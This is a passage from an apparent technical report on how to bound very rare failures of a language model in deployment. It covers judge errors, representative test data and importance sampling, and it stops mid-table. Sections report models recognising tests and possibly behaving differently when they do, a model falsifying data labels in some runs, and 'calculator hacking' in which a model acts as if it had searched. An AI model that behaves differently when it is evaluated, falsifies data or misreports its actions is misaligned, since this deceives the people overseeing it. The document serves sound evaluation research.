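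The company can also use a program to grade the model's responses to some requests. If testers invent a customer and write a request from someone with no right to the file, the program only has to check whether the model released it. With real requests, the company doesn't know in advance whether the caller has a right to the file. A caller might give the right date of birth but an old address, or the model might withhold the file but confirm that the customer has an account. Deciding whether either case is a failure takes judgement, so the company has to rely on people or another model.

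### Errors in answer keys

Even when a program does the grading, the answer key may be wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took samples from fifteen popular test sets and checked by hand every question on which at least one leading model disagreed with the answer key. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 of 300 questions as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed and corrected the answer to one more. One of the flawed problems gave the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end.

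These flaws accounted for about half of the models' apparent errors. The average model got 10.1 of the original 300 questions wrong, but only 5.2 of the 274 that remained after the corrections. Some errors were real, and even OpenAI's o1, among the best models of the time, failed on two of the 274. Those models are now well out of date, but errors in the answer key are a problem whichever model is tested. A test set with one faulty question in eleven cannot measure a failure rate of one in a hundred.

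Careful checking reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Vendrow and colleagues would have missed any error in the answer key if every model gave the same wrong answer. A separate team of experts had checked 100 of the high-school mathematics questions, and the two sets of labels differed on one question, because an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. One mistake in 100 is a good result for human graders, but it is more than three million times the company's target failure rate. Templates avoid most of these errors because a formula supplies the answers. A mistake in the formula would affect many variants at once, so testers would probably notice it.

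### What a judge's mistakes do to the count

Two numbers describe a judge that answers yes or no. The sensitivity s is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If the model fails at rate p, the judge flags this share of all outputs:

r = ps + (1 − p)f

A judge that never raises a false alarm but misses some failures does limited harm. Each test reveals a failure with probability ps, so a run without a flag gives a bound on ps instead of p. The number of tests for a 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/p to

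n ≈ 3 / (ps)

If the judge catches 80% of wrongful releases, the company needs about 1.4 billion tests instead of 1.1 billion.

False alarms cause more trouble. With f at 0.1%, the judge flags about one acceptable output in every 1,000, so the company will never see a billion tests without a flag. People have to review the flags, and the run counts as failure-free only if they reject every one. The share of flags that are real failures is

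ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When f is far larger than p, this share is close to zero. If the company's model fails at exactly the target rate, about one flag in 456,000 is real. The table shows the workload for 1.4 billion tests, assuming the judge catches 80% of failures and human grading costs $10 per item, as before. On average, three of the flags in each row are real.

| False-alarm rate | Flags to review | Flags per real failure | Cost of review |
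|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 million | 4.6 million | $137 million |
| 0.1% | 1.37 million | 456,000 | $13.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13,700 | 4,600 | $137,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 137 | 47 | $1,370 |

Reviewing 1.37 million flags at two minutes each would take about 46,000 hours. The company must also pay to run the model that does the first round of judging. If that costs two cents an output, the same as the release decision itself, it adds another $27 million.

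A large company could afford all this, but its reviewers would have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, they would report about 1,400 wrongful releases that never happened, and even a perfect model would fail. A second and third review would remove most of these mistakes. But reviewers also miss real failures, which lowers the sensitivity, s, of the whole procedure. If they recognise 90% of the real failures that reach them, s falls from 0.8 to 0.72 and the number of tests required rises to 1.5 billion.

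### Correcting the flagged share

If the company knew s and f, it could try to estimate the failure rate without reviewing the flags. Rearranging the equation for the flagged share gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for prevalence estimates in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges. It works well when failures are common. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 10% of right ones. Confidence intervals based on the raw verdicts hardly ever contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

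The accuracy of the corrected result depends on the estimates of s and f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether points raised by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94. The researchers used these figures to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. If it had flagged 10% of those, the corrected share of similar pairs would be 8.1%. But three mistakes in 94 are compatible with any false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%, and across that range the corrected share falls from 10.8% to 1.3%. This uncertainty is too large for the method to measure a true share of one in 1,000.

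Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, it is

Var(p̂) ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where the judge grades n outputs, and people have separately labelled m₀ acceptable outputs and m₁ failures. As p shrinks, the last term in the brackets disappears, but the first two stay about as large as f makes them.

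Suppose people label 10,000 acceptable outputs and find that the judge wrongly flags a fraction f = 0.1% of them. The uncertainty in f alone gives the estimated failure rate a standard error of about 0.04%, which is 144,000 times the company's target. They would have to label about 200 trillion outputs to reduce the standard error to the target. If they graded everything themselves without error, 1.1 billion outputs would be enough.

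Even if the company knew f exactly, it could not detect three real failures by subtracting the expected number of false alarms, because the actual number in 1.4 billion tests would typically vary by about 1,200 in either direction by chance. Human review can find the real failures because it removes false alarms one at a time.

### Combining human and machine labels

Several methods use a small set of human labels to correct for errors in a large set of machine labels. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into a pass-or-fail test. People label a small set of outputs to estimate s, the share of failures that the automated judge flags, and f, the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge labels a large set. If α is the highest failure rate allowed, the model passes when the flagged share of the large set is below f + (s − f)α by a required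 margin, which is wider when there are few human labels. The main simulation set α at 25% and used 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels.

Feng and colleagues also derived when this does better than ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. For a model close to the limit, their condition reduces to

(s − f)² > s(1 − s)/(1 − p) + f(1 − f)/p

A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable outputs meets this condition at a failure rate of 25%, where the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.48. At a failure rate of 5%, the right side rises to 1.89 and the judge is no longer worth using. When failures are very rare and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8, the false-alarm rate f must be less than about half the failure rate p. The company would need a judge that raised a false alarm less than once in 760 million outputs. Feng and colleagues warn that their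 approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

Current judges are often not good enough, even when failures are common. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. Human labels alone did at least as well as the corrected machine labels for every judge, though stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to beating them. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

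*Prediction-powered inference* tolerates a poor judge better. It starts with the failure rate in the small, human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the shares of cases the judge flags in the large and small samples. The weight on this adjustment can shrink towards zero if the judge is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in simulations that the method's intervals stayed close to their stated 95% coverage as the judge got worse. With a useless judge, though, the estimate depends only on the human labels. If people graded 10,000 release decisions and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 300 wrongful releases a day.

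### How accurate model judges are

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found percent-level false-alarm rates in model judges. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process audio, checked its judge on 500 outputs. The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe outputs but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.7%.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler had two judges grade the answers that Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave to questions with known solutions. The table shows s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

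| Judge | Subject | Grading Gemma 3 | Grading Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Testers who measure a judge's errors on one model's answers and reuse the figures for another model can therefore reach badly wrong conclusions. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, doing this favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. A company that replaces its model must also measure the judge's errors again.

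A model judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), model judges are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A wrongful release of records is more like the second group, because the text of the reply may look ordinary.

Judges have done worst in tests where someone is trying to make the model misbehave. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that four models gave to harmful requests, many of them disguised to get past the models' defences. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four specialised judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample makes them look worse than they would in general use, because another judge had already flagged every reply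 in it, leaving few of the plain refusals that are easy to grade.

### Failures that the judge misses

The researchers had people label only flagged replies because labelling the rest would have cost too much, so nobody knows how many harmful replies the first judge missed. The company would face a more extreme version of this problem. It can measure f on ordinary outputs, nearly all of which are acceptable, but it needs real failures to measure s.

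The company needs only 14 failures to be 95% confident that s is at least 0.8, provided the judge catches them all. But at the target rate, people would have to read about five billion outputs to find 14 wrongful releases. Reading only the flagged outputs would not reveal the judge's misses, which are all among the outputs it passes. About one in 1.8 billion of those would be a wrongful release.

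Testers have to write failures themselves, provoke them with unusual requests or collect them from weaker models. The measured s, the share of failures the judge catches, then applies only to those examples. A good model's remaining failures may be subtler, because its developers have already dealt with the obvious ones, so a judge that catches every example may miss most of the real failures.

Software engineers recognised this difficulty long before language models. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1994), in *The effect of imperfect error detection on reliability assessment via life testing*, found that testers can sometimes still reach very low bounds when some failures go unnoticed. However, they cannot reach any level of confidence they like in those bounds without very strong assumptions about how well they detect failures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's judge cannot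 recognise one kind of wrongful release. More tests without a reported failure would not reduce that 10%, because such a judge would report no failures of this kind however often they occurred.

A judge is most likely to miss a failure when it resembles the model it is grading. Suppose a model releases a file because it takes a forged letter of authority for genuine. A judge with similar training may make the same mistake and approve the decision. If so, its sensitivity to this failure is close to zero, even if it caught every example the testers wrote. Giving the judge information that the model did not have, such as a register of the letters that customers have really signed, can reduce the risk.

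Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If three judges each missed 20% of failures independently, all three would miss only 0.8%. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges tend to be wrong about the same replies. Three of the four judges had an accuracy of 51% to 59% overall, but only 17% to 30% on the replies that all the other judges got wrong. For some kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

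### Counting borderline outputs

Testers can also make the judge stricter, so that it flags borderline outputs as well as clear failures. The company might count every case in which the model confirms that an account exists, or releases a file after an incomplete identity check. Kaur points out that a stricter rule raises the measured rate and can make flagged cases common enough to measure with a test of practical size. If borderline cases occur once in 10,000 requests, testers will see about ten in 100,000 tests, and they can tell fairly soon whether a new version of the model produces fewer.

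But the stricter rule changes which event the testers count. If every wrongful release also counts as borderline, an upper bound on the borderline rate is also an upper bound on the rate of wrongful releases, though a very loose one. With a borderline rate of one in 10,000, the company would meet its target only if no more than one borderline case in 36,500 were a wrongful release. Showing that takes about 110,000 borderline cases without a wrongful release, which is again about 1.1 billion requests. The share of borderline cases that are wrongful releases can also change between versions of the model. If developers train the model to stop confirming that accounts exist, the borderline rate will fall even if the model releases just as many files to the wrong people.

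## Making test requests stand for real use

Even a perfect judge grades only the requests that testers send. In the formula p = Σ P(x) · F(x), a run without failures limits p only for the probabilities P(x) that the testers used to draw requests. If customers send requests with different probabilities, the failure rate in use is a different quantity, which the run does not limit.

Kaur gives a counterexample. Suppose a model fails on only one kind of request, which hardly ever appears in the tests but makes up nearly all of real use. The model will almost certainly pass the tests, but it will fail almost every time a customer uses it.

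Much smaller differences would still harm the company. Say its testers write 1.1 billion requests, none of them from a person acting for a customer who has died. Real users send 100 such requests a day, and the model wrongly releases the file in one case out of ten. The 95% upper bound of 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ is correct for the test requests, but in real use the model wrongly releases ten files a day.

To carry a bound over from tests to real use, the company needs an assumption that links the two. For example, if no request is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, then

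failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in tests

and the company needs c times as many tests. This doesn't help if customers send kinds of request that the testers never could have sent. All of those might fail, so the bound can't be lower than their share of real use. To reach its target, the company would have to know that such requests arrive less than once a year, or have some other reason to trust the model with them.

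Ladkin shows why even a tiny difference between past and future inputs matters. Some critical programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of input values switches them into maintenance mode. The maker's operating records usually don't include that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the program will occasionally fail, even though the old and new input distributions differ at only a single point. With a language model, nobody knows in advance which requests will cause such failures.

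### How public test sets compare with ordinary use

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. One method scored similarity by shared words, and another used a neural network to compare meaning. Requests within the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by meaning, but their average similarity to the users' queries was only 0.057 and 0.055, respectively. On other measures of distance, the two test sets were about as far from each other as from the users' queries.

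These figures compare only the text of the requests, and sets with different text can still produce failures equally often. But the figures do show that nobody should assume the sets are interchangeable. Kaur also cautions that the queries come from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test sets resemble the real attacks they are meant to imitate. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

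### Where representative requests come from

Nobody can write down the operational profile of a service that accepts free text, but testers can sample from it by selecting past requests at random. The sample follows the profile of the period it comes from.

If clerks have handled the company's requests until now, their records are the obvious source of test requests. But the company needs 1.1 billion, so it would have to go back three years, to when it had different products and fraudsters used different stories. The last month alone would provide 30 million requests, and a test on those without failures would give an upper bound of 10⁻⁷ on the failure rate, or about 37 wrongful releases a year. Customers may also write differently to a model than they did to a clerk.

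Failure rates can change quickly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is a study of ChatGPT failures written entirely by employees of its maker, OpenAI. It found that the rate of the typical kind of failure varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. A change in the model or its use requires new evidence. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an undeclared change to a tool or to the system that runs the model can also make old records unrepresentative.

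A beta test provides current requests from real customers, but slowly. If the company sent 1% of its traffic to the new model, collecting 1.1 billion requests would take 300 years. The customers who volunteer may differ from the rest. Zhao and colleagues also note that a live trial exposes users to the risk under assessment. Here, every failure would be a real wrongful release. The company could avoid this by running the model alongside the clerks and acting only on the clerks' decisions.

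Testers can also have another model play the customer. Simulated users can produce any number of new conversations and, unlike recorded customers, react to what the model says. OpenAI used them to test GPT-6 Astra in long, deliberately difficult conversations about mental health and self-harm, and warned that the error rates do not represent average real traffic. Even in tests that aren't meant to be difficult, simulated users send the kinds of request their designers thought of. If the designers forgot about requests concerning customers who have died, the simulated users will probably leave them out too.

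### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Replaying recorded conversations is the best-tested way to estimate a new model's failure rate before release. Williams and colleagues cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure, and the share of replies that failed was the forecast. After release, the researchers applied the same judge to real traffic to check the forecast. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

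The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. The last column is the larger of the two rates, forecast or actual, divided by the smaller.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
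| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

Across three releases, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which it chose because earlier models had failed on them, predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13.

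For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. On average, these forecasts were no more accurate than the simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They were more accurate mainly where rates changed a lot.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Ladkin describes a similar surprise with conventional software. A developer was certain that a program did not depend on satellite navigation, but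 it stopped working properly soon after assessors switched on a jammer.

All but one of the errors in the table are underestimates, which are the dangerous kind when the aim is an upper bound. To allow for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, the company would need 23 billion tests instead of 1.1 billion.

The failures in these forecasts were also far more common than wrongful releases may be. With about 700,000 replies from real use, Williams and colleagues could count on noticing a new kind of failure only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies, which is about 10,000 times the company's target rate. This assumes that their search would find any kind of failure that appeared ten times.

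Privacy restricts which conversations developers can replay. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. A company that did the same would not test how its model responds to an attached file such as a forged letter of authority.

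Outside researchers usually can't access private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting others publish their conversations. They replayed about 100,000 of these with OpenAI models that were two to three years newer. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, and for six kinds of failure associated with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

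Agents are difficult to replay even with private data, because their actions depend on files and databases that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and past responses from the same tools. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and an imitated transcript and asked which was real. It mistook the imitation for the real transcript 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids. OpenAI reported 42.6% in a later test with GPT-6 Astra.

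### Tests that resemble each other

To produce a billion requests, the company would probably write templates and have a program fill in names, dates and account numbers. If the model handles one variant of a template correctly, it will probably handle the next one too, so the second variant adds less information than an unrelated request would. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent tests that would give as much information as a given set of related tests.

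Kaur estimates it with a standard correction from survey statistics. If n tests come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

The correlation is 0 if the results of tests in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always the same. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The company's 1.1 billion tests would then count as only about 320 million independent tests, and it would need 3.7 billion to make up the difference. Adding variants helps less and less, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation. For a million templates and a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10 million, less than 1% of the 1.1 billion independent tests the company needs.

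The correction is only approximate, as Kaur warns, and this matters when testers see no failures. The design effect describes how much an observed failure rate would vary between runs. The rule of three depends on the chance of seeing no failures, which also depends on how the failures are spread over the templates. In the first three rows below, failures are rare, each template has 25 variants and the correlation is 0.1.

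| How failures are spread | Increase in tests needed | Tests the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| A few templates fail on one variant in ten, the others never fail | 2.7 times | 2.9 billion |
| Failure rates vary between templates according to a beta distribution | 2.0 times | 2.2 billion |
| A tenth of failures come from templates that always fail, the rest occur independently | 1.1 times | 1.2 billion |
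| Design effect | 3.4 times | 3.7 billion |

Kaur recommends the model in the second row as the more principled method. But after a run without failures, the company can't tell which row is right. It can't estimate the correlation, because every test had the same result. It would have to measure the correlation on a weaker model or on borderline outputs, and assume that wrongful releases follow the same pattern.

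In Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, graders flagged four of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. According to Kaur, the report mentions that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. If the other three did so at a similar rate, the correlation between responses to the same prompt was about 0.5 and the design effect about 3, so the 1,640 responses were worth about 550 independent ones. Anthropic did not publish the correlation, and without it the effective sample size could be anywhere from 328 to 1,640.

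### Many requests or many answers

In the formula for the failure rate, F(x) is the *elicitation probability*, the probability that request x, sent once, produces the unwanted behaviour. It can be any number from 0 to 1 because a language model's output is partly random. Testers can measure it by sending the same request many times, but they also need many different requests to learn how often customers will meet a failure.

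Suppose the company picks 1,100 past requests at random and sends each one a million times. If none of these 1.1 billion tests fails, the company can be confident that the model is very reliable on those 1,100 requests. But up to 0.27% of all real requests might still fail every time, which would mean about 2,700 wrongful releases a day.

Repeating a prompt reveals failures that a single answer would miss. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o and three smaller models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on about 225 prompts from a set of safety tests. With three answers per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then took 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Failures appeared on prompts that had seemed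 safe, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 answers.

Broadwater concludes that testing with few answers per prompt systematically underestimates the risk. Such testing does undercount the prompts that can fail, because a prompt that elicits a failure 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three attempts and almost no chance of passing 100. But the conclusion doesn't apply to the average failure rate, which three answers per prompt estimate without bias, though less precisely than 100 would.

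*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, which Broadwater published in February, used the same method and models with about 90 prompts, so it does not independently confirm the April paper. The April paper describes failures as more frequent at higher temperatures, but in the February paper the failure rates of three models hardly changed with temperature, and that of GPT-OSS fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

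The February study collected 9,000 answers from each model at temperature 0. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, those 9,000 answers gave only about as much information as 180 independent tests.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and then even a perfect sample of requests gives the wrong failure rate.

Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional test sets as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations were much harder to identify as tests. Their rates on all three of the researchers' measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates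 for real use.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. Researchers look for such thoughts in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found thoughts about being tested in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 had a rate of 27.7% at the high setting.

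Models may be getting better at recognizing replayed requests as tests. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original traffic, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%.

All these counts miss cases where a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized".

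Recognised tests weaken a bound in the same way as failures that the judge misses. If the model recognises a share t of the tests and never fails on them, but fails at its real rate p on the rest, the number of tests needed rises to

n ≈ 3 / ((1 − t)p)

The company would need 1.2 billion tests if its model recognised 9.6% of them, 2.2 billion if it recognised 50.6%, and about 100 billion if it recognised 98.9%. If the model recognised every test, no number would be enough. The company can't simply use a published figure for t, because the true value would be higher if the model recognised some tests without writing that down. The formula also assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical of real use.

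One of Apollo's experiments shows that a long run without failures can be weak evidence of reliability. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm false labels would do, it falsified none in another 20,000 runs. The rule of three would put the failure rate for that version of the task below 0.015%. But these were repeated runs of one task, and Apollo had only three days for its tests. Given these limits and the model's awareness of tests, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well the model was aligned.

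Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes that nothing around it is real. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. This supports the comparison between the two models, to the extent that written reasoning reveals awareness, but it doesn't give a failure rate for real use.

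Protecting privacy can make tests easier to recognise. The company should remove names and account numbers from recorded requests before replaying them, but a customer file full of blanks is an obvious sign of a test. If the company fills the blanks with invented details, they have to be consistent throughout the file, because a contradiction, such as an account opened before its owner was born, would also reveal the test.

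## Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

When testers send ordinary requests to a good model, nearly every test succeeds and adds little information. They can learn more from each test by choosing requests on which the model is likely to fail, as long as they correct for that choice when estimating the failure rate. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*, and analysts used it in finance and manufacturing long before language models existed.

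### Reweighting the tests

Suppose testers draw requests from a distribution Q of their own instead of the operational profile P. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) · F(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · F(x)

The last expression is an average over requests from Q, with each failure weighted by P(x)/Q(x). After n tests, testers add up the weights of the failures and divide by n. If they send one kind of request 1,000 times as often as customers do, each failure on it has a weight of 1/1,000.

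Suppose one in 10,000 of the company's requests comes with a letter of authority, in which a customer allows someone else to act for them. The model wrongly releases the file in one in 1,000 of these cases and never fails on other requests. Its overall failure rate is 10⁻⁷, or about 37 wrongful releases a year. The testers don't know how often the model fails, but they suspect that letters cause failures, so they include a letter in half of their 10,000 tests.

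| Requests | Share in real use | Share in tests | Weight | Tests | Failures, on average | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a letter | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 5 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Without a letter | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Five failures with a weight of 0.0002 each add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 10,000 tests gives the correct failure rate of one in 10 million. With ordinary sampling, the testers would need an average of 50 million tests to see five failures, 5,000 times as many.

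The method works only if Q can produce every request on which the model might fail. In symbols, Q(x) must be above zero wherever P(x) · F(x) is. If the testers had sent only requests with letters, they would never have found failures on other requests, however many tests they ran.

In practice, a small chance of producing such requests isn't enough. Suppose the model also fails on one in a million requests without a letter, so its true failure rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The 5,000 tests without letters have only a 0.5% chance of including one of these failures. If they include none, the estimate stays near 10⁻⁷, eleven times too low. If they include one, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, 180 times too high. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but the company runs the test once and will almost certainly get the low figure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*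 (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

The best Q is proportional to P(x) · F(x). If the model either always or never fails on a given request, every test drawn from this Q is a failure with weight p, so a single test gives the failure rate. But constructing this Q requires already knowing where all the failures are, so testers have to approximate it.

### Learning which requests fail

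The *cross-entropy method*, which Rubinstein published in 1999, improves Q in rounds, using the failures found so far. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applied it to three models and nine templates of school mathematics problems. The researchers put each question to a model several times and counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

The failures were highly concentrated in questions with particular numbers. On one template, 82% of a small GPT-OSS model's failures came from questions in which 2/7 of some juggling balls were blue. The model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a second template, 86% of a Qwen model's failures came from recipes whose ratio of sugar to water ended in 1, because the model needlessly converted cups into teaspoons. On a third, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from questions in which a field had an area of 35, and the model repeatedly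 got 35 × 43 wrong.

The algorithm exploits this concentration as follows.

1. Give every value of every blank in the template the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of questions from the current distribution and find the ones that the model gets wrong.
3. For each value of each blank, calculate its share of these failures, weighting every failure by P/Q.
4. Move the value's probability a tenth of the way towards that share.
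5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.

The blank for the share of blue balls has 31 possible values, so 2/7 starts with a probability of 3%. If 82% of the weighted failures in every round contain 2/7, its probability rises to about 55% after ten rounds. The researchers then mixed the learned distribution with the original one. The original made up 10% to 50% of the mixture, which kept every question possible and prevented any weight from exceeding ten.

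The method was compared with ordinary sampling by counting how many questions each needed for a confidence interval of the same width. The table shows the reduction in questions for some combinations when the original distribution made up 10% of the mixture.

| Model | Problem | 4 answers per question | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 1.1 times | 2.8 times | 156 times |
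| Qwen2.5-Math | Fruit harvest | 5.4 times | 15.8 times | 17.1 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Length of fish | 3.7 times | 6.5 times | 16.4 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 1.1 times | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |

Majority voting removes occasional slips, so the remaining failures are more concentrated and the savings tend to grow with the number of answers per vote. The 156-fold saving is exceptional, since the next best combination of model and template saved about 17-fold. The method saved almost nothing on the popcorn problem, where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its errors were spread more evenly.

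These savings are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers already knew the failure rates almost exactly from a large store of answers. They reported savings only for settings in which 98% to 100% of the 99% confidence intervals had contained the true rate, and then picked the most efficient. Testers who don't know the failure rate can't choose their settings this way.

The larger problem is that nine of the 27 combinations are missing from the results because the model made no mistakes on about 100,000 questions. These are the combinations in which a model may have reached five nines. The lowest failure rate estimated was 0.017%, or 17 failures in 100,000.

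The algorithm can't improve until a round contains a failure, because without one, step 3 has no data and the distribution stays the same. The largest searches drew a million questions over ten rounds. If the company's model failed at exactly the target rate, a million requests would have a 0.27% chance of including at least one failure.

Older uses of the cross-entropy method often avoid this problem with a score that measures how close each test came to failing. The algorithm first concentrates on the tests with the highest scores, then raises the threshold in steps until it reaches real failures. An answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so it has no such score, but the company could use borderline outputs as an intermediate step. This would help only if wrongful releases happened on the same kinds of request as borderline outputs.

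### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

A failure can also be rare because the model answers the same request badly only once in thousands of attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this with the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. For each request, they took one answer with randomness switched off, then 10,000 with it on. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

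| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
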